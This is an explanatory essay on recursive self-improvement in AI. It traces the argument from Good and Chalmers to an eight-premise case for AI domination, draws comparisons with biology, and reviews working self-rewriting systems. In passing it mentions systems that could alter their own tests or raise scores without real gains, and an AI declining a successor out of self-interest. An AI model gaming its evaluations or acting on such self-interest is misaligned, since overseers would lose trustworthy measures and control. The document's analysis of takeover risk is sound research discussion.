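# Whether self-improving AI could come to dominate weaker intelligences

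## The argument and the assumptions it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, which is then better at making the next improvement. Some researchers expect this process, once started, to carry machines far beyond human ability, and some of them expect the machines or their owners to end up controlling everybody else. For decades, mainly a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and philosophers discussed the idea, but it has since spread to the companies that build AI. When the Harvard Gazette published *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* in October 2026, leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms had spent a month warning the public that their systems seemed to be slipping quickly out of human control.

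The argument is that intelligence, unlike physical strength, might be used to increase itself. A strong animal can use its strength to win food, territory and mates, but not to make its species stronger. Designing a thinking machine takes intelligence, so a machine that was good enough at this design work could design a more intelligent machine, which would be a better designer still. If the gains did not run out, machines would become far more intelligent than anything that could not improve in the same way, and would then set the terms on which weaker intelligences lived.

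In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, whether or not the system is conscious. A successor is a new AI system that an earlier one built wholly or partly, rather than a modified version of the earlier system itself. An intelligence explosion is growth in AI capability that speeds up because AI does the research behind it. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and it is described by its speed and by how widely developers share in it. Domination is the ability to decide outcomes and control resources even when others resist.

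Usage varies most for the term "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The looser definition above also covers systems that do only part of this work. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) dates the ambition to create self-improving software to the beginnings of computer science. The argument needs the stronger assumption that a system's improvements make it better at improving itself.

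### How the idea took shape

The fear that machines will dominate people is older than the idea that machines could improve themselves. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were building their own successors and would become "the inferior race". Butler expected people to do the building themselves and to lose their place slowly, "in the course of ages".

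The mathematician John von Neumann came closer in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He wanted to explain how simple organisms have had complex descendants. A machine tool must hold a full description of whatever it makes, plus rules for making it, which suggests that any machine should be more complicated than its products. Von Neumann proposed that automata below a critical size, which he guessed to be in the millions of parts, can build only simpler automata. Above that size the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others more complex and more capable than itself. The machine he sketched had a constructor that builds from a description, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs the two in turn. Given a description of the whole assembly, the machine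 reproduces, and a change in the description gives different offspring.

Nobody designs anything in von Neumann's scheme, though. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interpret his complexity threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by inherited variation. That is a better reading than the one in which he predicted an intelligence explosion. He showed that complexity can grow from one generation of machines to the next, but not whether intelligence can drive that growth.

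In a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Later writers usually date the paper to 1965.) Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this proviso, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it.

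The argument in this passage relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". Good gave a reason to think that the machine could take one step beyond its makers, but no reason here to think that later steps would be as large or as quick. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the name "singularity" for the event and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not believe that a machine of the sort Good described would be docile, and wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, wrote about the AI that would start the process. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term "seed AI" for an AI that can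 change its own architecture as well as learn new facts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) adds that a designer, unlike evolution, has foresight and can plan several changes at once, and that a machine can use whatever intelligence it already has to build more.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, so his timeline is much more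 cautious than Vinge's.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater.

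For the first step, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so engineers with forethought should be able to produce it too. The second step requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible. The third step is Good's argument as an induction, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ exceeds its makers by a ratio δ, greater than 1, and the thesis holds for every later generation, the nth system has at least δⁿ times the makers' capacity. A hundredfold increase would take 49 generations if capacity grew by 10 per cent each generation, or seven if it doubled.

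The thesis could fail in a way Chalmers considered, with a 10 per cent gain leading to 5 per cent at the next generation and then to 2.5. Every machine would still build a better one, but the series would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers doubted that returns would fall like this. He noted that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to produce a computer when the average person would produce nothing important. This is weak evidence, because it shows that talent matters a lot at one moment in history, whereas the thesis concerns what happens as each generation uses up the easier discoveries.

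"Intelligence" also may not name one measurable thing, and even if it does, an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word. It needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G does. The explosion would fail if G did not amplify itself, if H did not rise with G, or if nobody put the capacities to use. Chalmers thought the last was the most serious obstacle.

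Chalmers's argument ends at superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* extended it to control. In the Oxford Martin School's (2014) summary, the fate of humanity would come to depend on the machine, as the fate of many animal species now depends on humans. The philosopher Thorstad, himself a critic, lists Good, Chalmers and Bostrom among the defenders, along with the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a "nontrivial minority" of current AI researchers.

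### Eight premises

The full argument, from animals to domination, takes more premises than Chalmers used:

1. A species' strength does not act on the process that makes its members strong.
2. Designing minds is an intellectual task.
3. An AI system could become good enough to do it.
4. Each gain helps the next enough to keep growth going.
5. Nothing outside the loop stops it early.
6. The system, or its owners, run the loop.
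7. Superior intelligence gives power over weaker minds.
8. Rivals do not keep pace.

The argument depends least on premise 1, the claim about species. This premise explains why runaway growth in strength has not occurred in nature, and so why its absence should not reassure anyone about machines. If the premise were false, the argument would need another explanation for that absence, but the remaining premises could still be true.

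Good took it as obvious that designing minds is an intellectual task (premise 2). This claim fails if progress in AI comes mostly from things that a better mind cannot supply, such as larger factories or experiments that cannot be sped up. A much cleverer machine would then be only slightly better at building machines. The premise seems unlikely to be entirely false, since people do think when they design AI systems, but it could plausibly be partly false.

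If no AI becomes good enough at the work (premise 3), humans remain the designers and AI advances at the pace of human research, though it may still advance a long way. Even human-level ability might not be enough. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, observed that a human who can build an artificial equal has made something that can build another equal, but it doesn't logically follow that any machine in the series will surpass the human. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that people disagree about today's systems. Some think these systems match patterns in past work and cannot make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires, while others think they have enough human ideas to prototype and test new designs quickly. In Chalmers's version of the argument, AI may not need general human-level intelligence, because a self-amplifying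 skill in programming could be enough to start the process.

Premise 4 is a looser version of the proportionality thesis. If it is false, self-improvement levels off as just described. The plateau could lie below human ability or far above it, and Yudkowsky's later analysis of returns and Bostrom's rate equation are both attempts to determine which.

Even if the gains hold up, something outside the loop could run short (premise 5). Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of energy or some other resource, though he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Delays could also slow the loop without stopping it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months, while building new chip factories takes years. Vinge instead described a case in which hardware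 stops improving because nobody can automate the design work behind it. He thought people would remember the result as a golden age and as an end of progress.

An explosion also requires someone to want it (premise 6). Governments might forbid the work, and an advanced AI might decline to build a successor because doing so would not serve its interests. Chalmers thought such obstacles of motive were the most likely to stop an explosion. But competition is a motive to continue. Vinge argued that banning such machines merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. Chalmers found much the same view among cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States would not block the research for fear that a foreign power would finish it. If premise 6 fails, the capacity for an explosion exists but nobody uses it. This outcome is less stable than a plateau, because one defector may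 be enough to start an explosion.

The last two premises concern power. Greater intelligence might not bring power over weaker minds (premise 7) if the rapid improvement is narrow, so that an AI becomes far better at programming but not at politics or war. In Chalmers's terms, H would not follow G. The usual support for the premise is an analogy with animals. Vinge uses rabbits, and Zittrain uses a dog that wants to stop him leaving the house but hasn't worked out how. Zittrain also reported the sceptics' complaint, which seems fair, that the premise assumes what it ought to prove if superintelligence is defined as able to outwit people.

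If rivals do keep pace (premise 8), no single system or owner can dominate the others. Chalmers allowed that other AI+ systems might hold a dangerous one in check. This protects the rivals from each other, but it does much less for people who have no such system, because all of humanity could still be weaker than the evenly matched machines.

### Three conclusions

Writers on the subject often combine the claims that AI surpasses humans, that it does so suddenly, and that it then dominates them. For example, Chalmers combines the first two in *The Singularity: A Reply* when he defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence through successive generations.

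The claim that AI could surpass humans needs the fewest assumptions. Human engineers could in principle take AI past human ability without a self-improvement loop, and premises 2 to 6 only describe a faster way to do it.

How sudden a takeoff would be depends on numbers that the premises leave open, especially the size of each gain and the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. With Forethought's figure of three months per generation, gains of 10 per cent would take about twelve years to multiply capacity a hundredfold, while doublings would take 21 months. Faster hardware could also shorten the generations. Chalmers quotes an early calculation by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time. Once machines are the designers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total converges on four years.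 Physical limits rule out the infinite speed this implies, and a faster mind need not be a better one. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight. The speed of takeoff is also the main dispute in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Domination requires premises 7 and 8 as well as superior ability, but it does not strictly require speed, and Butler's machines took ages to achieve it. Speed does affect whether rivals can catch up. A developer six months ahead has a modest advantage when progress is slow, and possibly a decisive one when capability doubles every few weeks. The kind of loop also affects who gains power. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, and one that also needs new chips and factories to spread power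 across the countries and firms that make them.

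## Why a strong species does not breed itself stronger

Strength has helped animals win fights for hundreds of millions of years, yet no species has had the runaway growth in strength that some people predict for machine intelligence. This is because of how traits pass from one generation to the next, and biologists can write most of the explanation as one short equation.

### The breeder's equation

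Animal and plant breeders use the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict how far a trait will shift in one generation. Houchmandzadeh (2013) defines its terms in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*. The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the individuals that become parents minus the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is the average of the offspring minus that same generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects add up. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes heritability as the fraction of the change within one generation that reaches the next.

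Suppose a herd has an average strength of 100 units, the animals that breed average 110, and heritability is 0.3. S is then 10, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the offspring average 103. The other 7 units of the parents' advantage came from things like good feeding, luck and combinations of genes that break up in reproduction. A heritability of 0.3 is realistic for a trait of this kind. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) cites an average of 0.33 for body mass across 151 estimates.

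The herd is now stronger, but nothing in the equation makes its next gain larger. S depends on which animals breed, which in turn depends on food, predators, rivals and mates. Heritability, h², depends on how much genetic variation remains. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and a strong animal's mutations are no better than a weak one's. If S and h² stay the same, the herd gains 3 units every generation and reaches 130 after ten generations and 400 after a hundred. If greater strength did lead to larger gains, so that each generation added 3 per cent to its current strength, the herd would reach 134 after ten generations and about 1,920 after a hundred.

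In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky illustrated the same difference with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year collects a total of $10, then $20, then $30, which is a straight line, y = mt. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. Evolution under steady selection resembles the first case, where gains add up but don't compound.

Whether progress follows a straight line depends partly on the units. Large animals often vary more in absolute strength than small ones do, so S can rise with the average, and a steady percentage gain compounds when measured in kilograms. But the percentage does not rise, because the stronger animals are no better at choosing parents or producing mutations. Breeders who keep selecting for one trait also tend to reach a plateau eventually, most obviously because they have used up the genetic variation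 that selection works on.

The equation usually predicts well in experiments and on farms, according to *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, but prediction is much harder in wild populations. Bonnet and colleagues studied ten years of records on an alpine population of snow voles. Heavy voles survived better and had more young, which gave an S of 0.86 grams. With a heritability of 0.21, the equation predicted that the voles would gain about 0.17 grams a year. Their average mass hardly changed, and the genetic part of it fell by an estimated 0.29 grams a year. Plentiful food or a lack of parasites had probably made some voles both heavy and fertile, whatever their genes. Young voles with genes for heaviness were also more likely to die over the winter, perhaps because they were still growing when the snow came. A second method estimated the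 genetic decline at only 0.07 grams a year, with a margin of error that just reaches zero, so the size of the decline is quite uncertain.

The equation sometimes works in the wild too. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports a reasonable match between prediction and genetic change in the date red deer give birth, though the match could be partly a coincidence. The vole result matters more for the argument about strength, because it shows that being big and strong can help an individual a great deal without making its descendants bigger or stronger.

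### Costs, trade-offs and rivals

Selection almost everywhere favours larger and heavier individuals, and body size is moderately heritable, so the equation implies that species should be getting larger quickly. Bonnet and colleagues note that species tend to get larger over geological time, but orders of magnitude more slowly than the equation predicts. One likely reason is that being large has unmeasured disadvantages.

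Energy that an animal uses for one purpose is not available for another, as *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* observes, and muscle that is good for one purpose is often worse for another. Endurance depends largely on how much of a muscle's cross-section consists of slow-twitch fibres, and a larger share of these leaves less room for the fast fibres that give power. *Mass enhances speed but diminishes turn capacity in terrestrial pursuit predators* (Wilson, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) found that heavier pursuit predators run faster but turn less well. In *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey*, Emily Bennitt, a researcher at the University of Botswana, gives the examples of the lion, whose size lets it bring down large prey but limits its speed, and the cheetah, which has to be light to be fast and so cannot subdue a zebra.

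These trade-offs are common but not universal. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* mentions that among twelve species of one lizard family, the faster species have less endurance after adjusting for body size, but that another family shows no such pattern.

Rivals and prey also evolve. In the 1970s the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When one species adapts, another adapts in response, so both keep changing and neither gets further ahead on average. In *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (2018), Wilson, Hubel and colleagues measured what such a race may have produced. The predators' muscle fibres were 20 per cent more powerful than their prey's, and the predators could accelerate 37 per cent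 faster. Yet in simulated hunts the prey did better at lower speeds, where they could turn hard, and the predators needed their extra athleticism just to catch enough to live on. The study measured only living animals, so its results are consistent with an arms race but don't show that one took place.

*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, evolved alongside a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became steadily more resistant and the virus steadily more infectious. Resistance also had drawbacks for the bacteria, and as these built up, the bacteria responded less and less to selection. New types of each continued to replace old ones, but neither resistance nor infectivity rose any further. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and the drawbacks of resistance are greater, resistance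 and infectivity never escalated in this way.

An arms race does involve feedback, because a faster predator puts more pressure on its prey, and faster prey put more pressure on the predator. In the equation, one species' trait raises the other's S. This feedback is weak, though. Brockhurst and colleagues point out that many predators and prey are under very unequal pressure, since prey that lose a chase die, while a predator that loses one only misses a meal. Such races can end in a stable balance or in extinction. Even while a race lasts, strength only changes what selection favours and does not improve selection itself.

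### Cases where a trait does feed back

Mate choice is the oldest candidate for a real exception. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 post on recursive self-improvement, Tim Tyler objected that brainpower had always gone into making new brains, through sexual selection. If clever animals prefer clever mates, the trait affects its own S. Biologists have good evidence that mate choice can exaggerate a trait, such as the peacock's tail, but much weaker evidence that it enlarged the human brain. Yudkowsky allowed that selection on human brains may have accelerated over the last few million years, and named sexual selection as a possible cause. But our ancestors could only choose among the mates around them, not design better ones, and they may have preferred humor or faithfulness to intelligence.

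The biologist Richard Alexander proposed a stronger loop, which Mark Flinn and colleagues later developed as the ecological dominance and social competition hypothesis. Once early humans had largely mastered predators and the food supply, the main threat to any group was other humans. People then had to outthink neighbours who were also getting cleverer, so every rise in average intelligence made this harder. This is a Red Queen race within one species. Van Valen considered only races between species, but Brockhurst and colleagues argue that the idea also applies within species, where opponents are often under equal pressure.

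If the hypothesis is right, intelligence helped to increase the selection for intelligence, which is something premise 1 says strength cannot do for itself. The hypothesis would explain why human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. However, the evidence is indirect. Hunting, cooking, cooperation and social learning could all have favoured larger brains too, and there is only one human lineage to examine. Even if intelligence did affect which genetic variants were selected, random mutation still had to produce them.

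Cumulative culture is the exception with the best evidence. People add to what earlier generations knew, and writing, science and specialized work have each made it easier to discover more. Culture has also changed human genes. In populations with a long history of dairying, many adults can digest milk, which most adult mammals cannot do. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of granulysin, a gene that has one of the strongest signs of selection in the human lineage and is linked to resistance to tuberculosis. The disease emerged in people after they began to live in towns, so a human invention altered the selection on humans. But that selection made the survivors' descendants more resistant to tuberculosis, not more inventive, and the genetic changes that culture causes mostly do not increase inventiveness.

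Selective breeding shows what happens when an intelligent agent controls S. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* describes an experiment in which researchers chose which thale cress plants would breed for ten generations and measured S and R in each. Breeders can push a trait much harder than a wild environment usually does, and they can keep alive animals that would struggle to survive in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich treat this as different from blind evolution because agents with foresight direct it towards traits they want. The evidence that breeding works is overwhelming, but it does not contradict premise 1, because making oxen stronger does not improve the breeding programme that produces them.

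Humans could in principle close that gap by breeding or editing themselves. Embryo selection still follows the breeder's equation, because parents or doctors choose among embryos whose genes the parents already carry. Gene editing goes further, since it can introduce a variant that neither parent has. These methods already exist. A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited children in 2018, although he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. But nobody has shown that people made more intelligent by these methods would go on to improve them. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, partly because researchers understand so little about how genes affect brains and partly because each round takes about 18 years. He still thought that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society. Forethought's estimate uses three-month training runs, and 72 of those would fit into 18 years.

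### Whether machines already improve machines

Tyler also argued that computers had been helping to design the next computers for decades, so this feedback loop was nothing new. Ramez Naam, a software engineer, made the case in more detail in 2010, and Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses computers to design its chips. Better chips make those computers more powerful, which lets Intel run more sophisticated simulations and hand more design work to software. Intel is already a self-improving superintelligence by Naam's standard, since its people and machines together do things that no unaided person could. Yet its growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback in the real world generally runs into negative feedback.

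Vinding adds that the most advanced tools have always helped to build the next ones, and that human ingenuity is just one component of this process. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began to write better software, hardware and energy would soon limit their progress.

Hanson's example was a group that set out to create such a loop. Douglas Engelbart wrote in 1962 that computers could provide tools for building better tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson says few people can ever have been so far ahead in understanding a technology (Hanson and Yudkowsky). But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

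In the 2008 post that drew Tyler's comment, Yudkowsky had already answered the claim that humanity is improving itself. He thought that people who make this claim overlook how much the brain contributes. He separated the work behind an invention into levels. Natural selection built the brain, the brain does the thinking, people use science to discover things, and the resulting knowledge lets them build a bridge or a chip. People had built on earlier knowledge and improved their methods, but the brain had stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," he wrote. If an AI is asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses, and it succeeds, it can install the new method in itself and work on the next problem with an improved mind.

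A weakness of this reply is that people do not think with brains alone. An engineer with a library, a simulator and a thousand colleagues can solve problems that the same brain could not have solved ten thousand years ago, so the whole system that does the thinking has changed. Hanson similarly answered that earlier kinds of growth also opened up new channels for growth, and that the question is how much the new case resembles them.

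Naam and Vinding are right that feedback between machines is old and has not produced a runaway. But each of their examples includes human minds, which worked at about the same speed throughout, so the examples cannot show what would happen without them. Yudkowsky's distinction does not show that a loop without human minds would accelerate, either. He noted himself that a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, may be able to optimize its own code, but that this makes it faster only once.

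### What is new and what is only faster

AI has several advantages over animals that don't depend on machines designing other machines. A developer that finds a model 10 units better than the average can copy it exactly and keep all 10 units, where the herd kept 3. It can also produce a new generation in months. Boudry and Friederich add that a designer's foresight allows large leaps, and that improvements can spread between AI systems that are not parent and child. For the herd, these advantages would amount to a steeper line or the ability to borrow from another herd. They can make progress very fast, but they would speed up gains in strength just as much if muscles were as easy to copy and redesign.

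Intelligence, unlike strength, can be used to improve itself. This has happened to some extent in humans through culture, and perhaps through competition between people, but humans have never been able to redesign the brains their intelligence depends on. An AI that did AI research could work on the system its own intelligence depends on. The size of each step, m, would then depend on the level already reached, y, which has never been the case for strength.

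Machines can take over the work of designing new systems gradually, and Intel's loop is an early part of that process. If people and machines each do half the work, one after the other, infinitely fast machines would only double the pace. If people do a tenth, the pace can rise at most tenfold. The limit disappears only when people do none of the work, and by then something else, such as the supply of chips, may have become the slowest part.

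## How an AI system could work on its own design

To improve its own design, an AI system would have to do the work that AI developers do now. A developer proposes a change, implements it, trains or runs the changed system, and measures how well it does. The developer keeps the change if it helped, discards it otherwise, and then starts another round. An AI could take over any of these steps. The process becomes recursive when the improved system does some of the work in the next round.

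*EvoMaster* (2026) records one complete run by an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions such as running code. The agent had to train a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to do better on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It read the scoring code, found training data and trained a first version, which scored zero in a small trial. It then changed the format of the training examples and the way it chose among saved versions of the model. The final version got 30 per cent of the full test right, a modest success, since each question has four options and guessing would get about 25 per cent. The agent improved a much weaker model rather than itself.

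### What an AI can change

The core of a modern AI system is a model, which has an architecture (the plan of its network) and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. Developers surround the model with a scaffold, or harness, which includes standing instructions, memory, tools and the code that connects them. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that can edit its own instructions, memory, stored skills, built-in tools and links to outside tools. These edits take effect immediately and require no training.

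Changes to the training data or code take effect only after another training run. A new architecture usually means training a model from the beginning, and new chips need factories. The parts an AI can change most easily are therefore mostly outside the model. Better tools help a model use the ability it already has, but they probably can't add as much as a better model would.

AI already does some of the work on most of these parts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists systems that revise their own outputs, adapt their own harnesses, train on data they generate and, increasingly, carry out AI research. Models also evaluate checkpoints, the versions that developers save during training, and help steer training runs, according to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at one company.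 People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files.

People still do more of the work at the start and end of the loop, choosing what to try and judging the result. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic, but that developers have to check it line by line and humans still decide which part the AI should improve. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build experiments, but they did not change their approach when it had obviously failed.

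### What the "self" is

An AI can alter itself in place, for example by rewriting its own tools, or it can build a successor with new weights. Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on which of these counts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI designing and creating a better AI, which then does the same. Yampolskiy points out that the difference fades over many rounds, because a system that keeps rewriting itself may end up with almost none of its original code. He suggests reading the term as "recursive source-code improvement", which avoids deciding whether the result is still the same self. This seems right for the question of whether AI capability could grow uncontrollably, since that requires a series of better designers but not a single lasting individual, while identity matters more for whether a system would want to build its successor.

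In practice, what improves is often a whole laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can happen through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, with no single AI rewriting itself. The people are then part of the "self" that improves. Yampolskiy calls this process indirect and doubts that it counts as self-improvement while the scientists stay the same. Self-improvement is ordinary if the "self" is the whole laboratory, since laboratories have always used their results to work better, but rare if it is only the model. Under either definition, the share of the work that people still do limits how fast the improvement can go.

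Some recent uses of the term are looser still. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), language models wrote and revised programs that control a simulated robot. Revising the previous program worked better than starting again in every controlled comparison, and the finished programs succeeded in 98.7 per cent of new trials with no model running. But only the programs improved. The models that wrote them did not change, and the paper does not claim that they became better at writing such programs. Gains of this sort can accumulate, but they do not compound because they don't make the models better at producing further gains.

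*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets out what evidence would settle such cases. A before-and-after comparison can show that one change helped. Showing that a system has built a better successor also requires evidence that the successor inherits the change, uses it and keeps the gain. To show that a system has become better at making improvements, researchers have to run the old and new methods of improvement from the same starting point, with the same resources, and see which produces better changes. Good's argument depends on this last kind of progress, for which researchers have much less evidence than for useful single changes.

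### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an idealized machine that could prove its changes to itself were improvements. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine starts with a program for doing its task and a formal description of its own code, hardware, surroundings and goal. While it works on the task, another part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is expected to achieve its goal.

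The theorem it has to prove has the form

U(rewrite now) > U(keep the present code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the value of anything better that the machine might find by waiting, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting as well as better than the present code. The same test covers changes to the code that makes rewrites, and changes to the code that modifies that code, without a separate rule for each level. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call this the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement, and say that no system in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

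The most direct method, as Yampolskiy describes it, is to search every possible piece of source code up to some length and pick one that provably does better. One difficulty is the size of the search, since there are 2⁸⁰⁰, or more than 10²⁴⁰, possible files of only 100 bytes, and useful programs are far longer. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, also implies that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it has a property such as being very intelligent.

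An AI system that found a promising change to its own design would rarely be able to prove that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove what the effect will be, so it is much easier to add the tool and see whether the agent solves more problems.

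Every working system tests changes to its design instead of proving that they are improvements, but testing gives no guarantee. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. He also warns that errors too small to affect the score can accumulate over many generations until something breaks, and that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own. A system that relies on a score can also find changes that only raise the score.

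### Systems that rewrite their own tools

One of the simplest working self-improvement loops is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues first described in 2023. It is a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then its own code. The model's weights and the measure of success stay the same. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose with each iteration when the model was GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A loop like this can evidently reduce performance if its model is too weak, which resembles von Neumann's idea of a critical size.

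The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

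After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing their own work. The Polyglot scores are more convincing because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the models had probably seen SWE-bench in training.

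Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model that did all the rewriting, never changed, and retraining it would have been expensive. People also chose the tests and wrote the rules for the archive, which the agents could not alter. The run ended after a set number of rounds, so it does not show how far the gains would have gone.

In one version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and this version did worse. That is some evidence that the agents in the full version became better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a better coding agent will be better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because the rewriting is a coding task. But the best coder does not necessarily produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by estimating how well their whole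 lines of descent will do.

*Dalek* cites a more recent comparison that gave each method the same feedback and computing budget. Systems that rewrote their own harnesses did not consistently beat the much simpler method of letting the original model do more computing on each problem, and their improvements carried over poorly to new tasks. Some of the apparent self-improvement may just be the effect of more attempts.

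Researchers have since tried to let systems change the parts that stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents put the agent and the procedure for modifying it into one program, so the system can edit both. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, though only in controlled stages. A system that can change its own test could improve a bad one, but it could also make the test easier to pass.

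### Systems that improve algorithms and training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the better programs become the starting points for more changes. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) credits it with new results on a range of open problems, including a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a language model. It has also worked on scheduling and on code close to the hardware. Discoveries like these could speed up the training of the next model, so AlphaEvolve may contribute to the company's wider loop of using AI to improve AI. But its search does not change the language model that proposes the programs, and it works only on problems for which people can supply an automatic evaluator.

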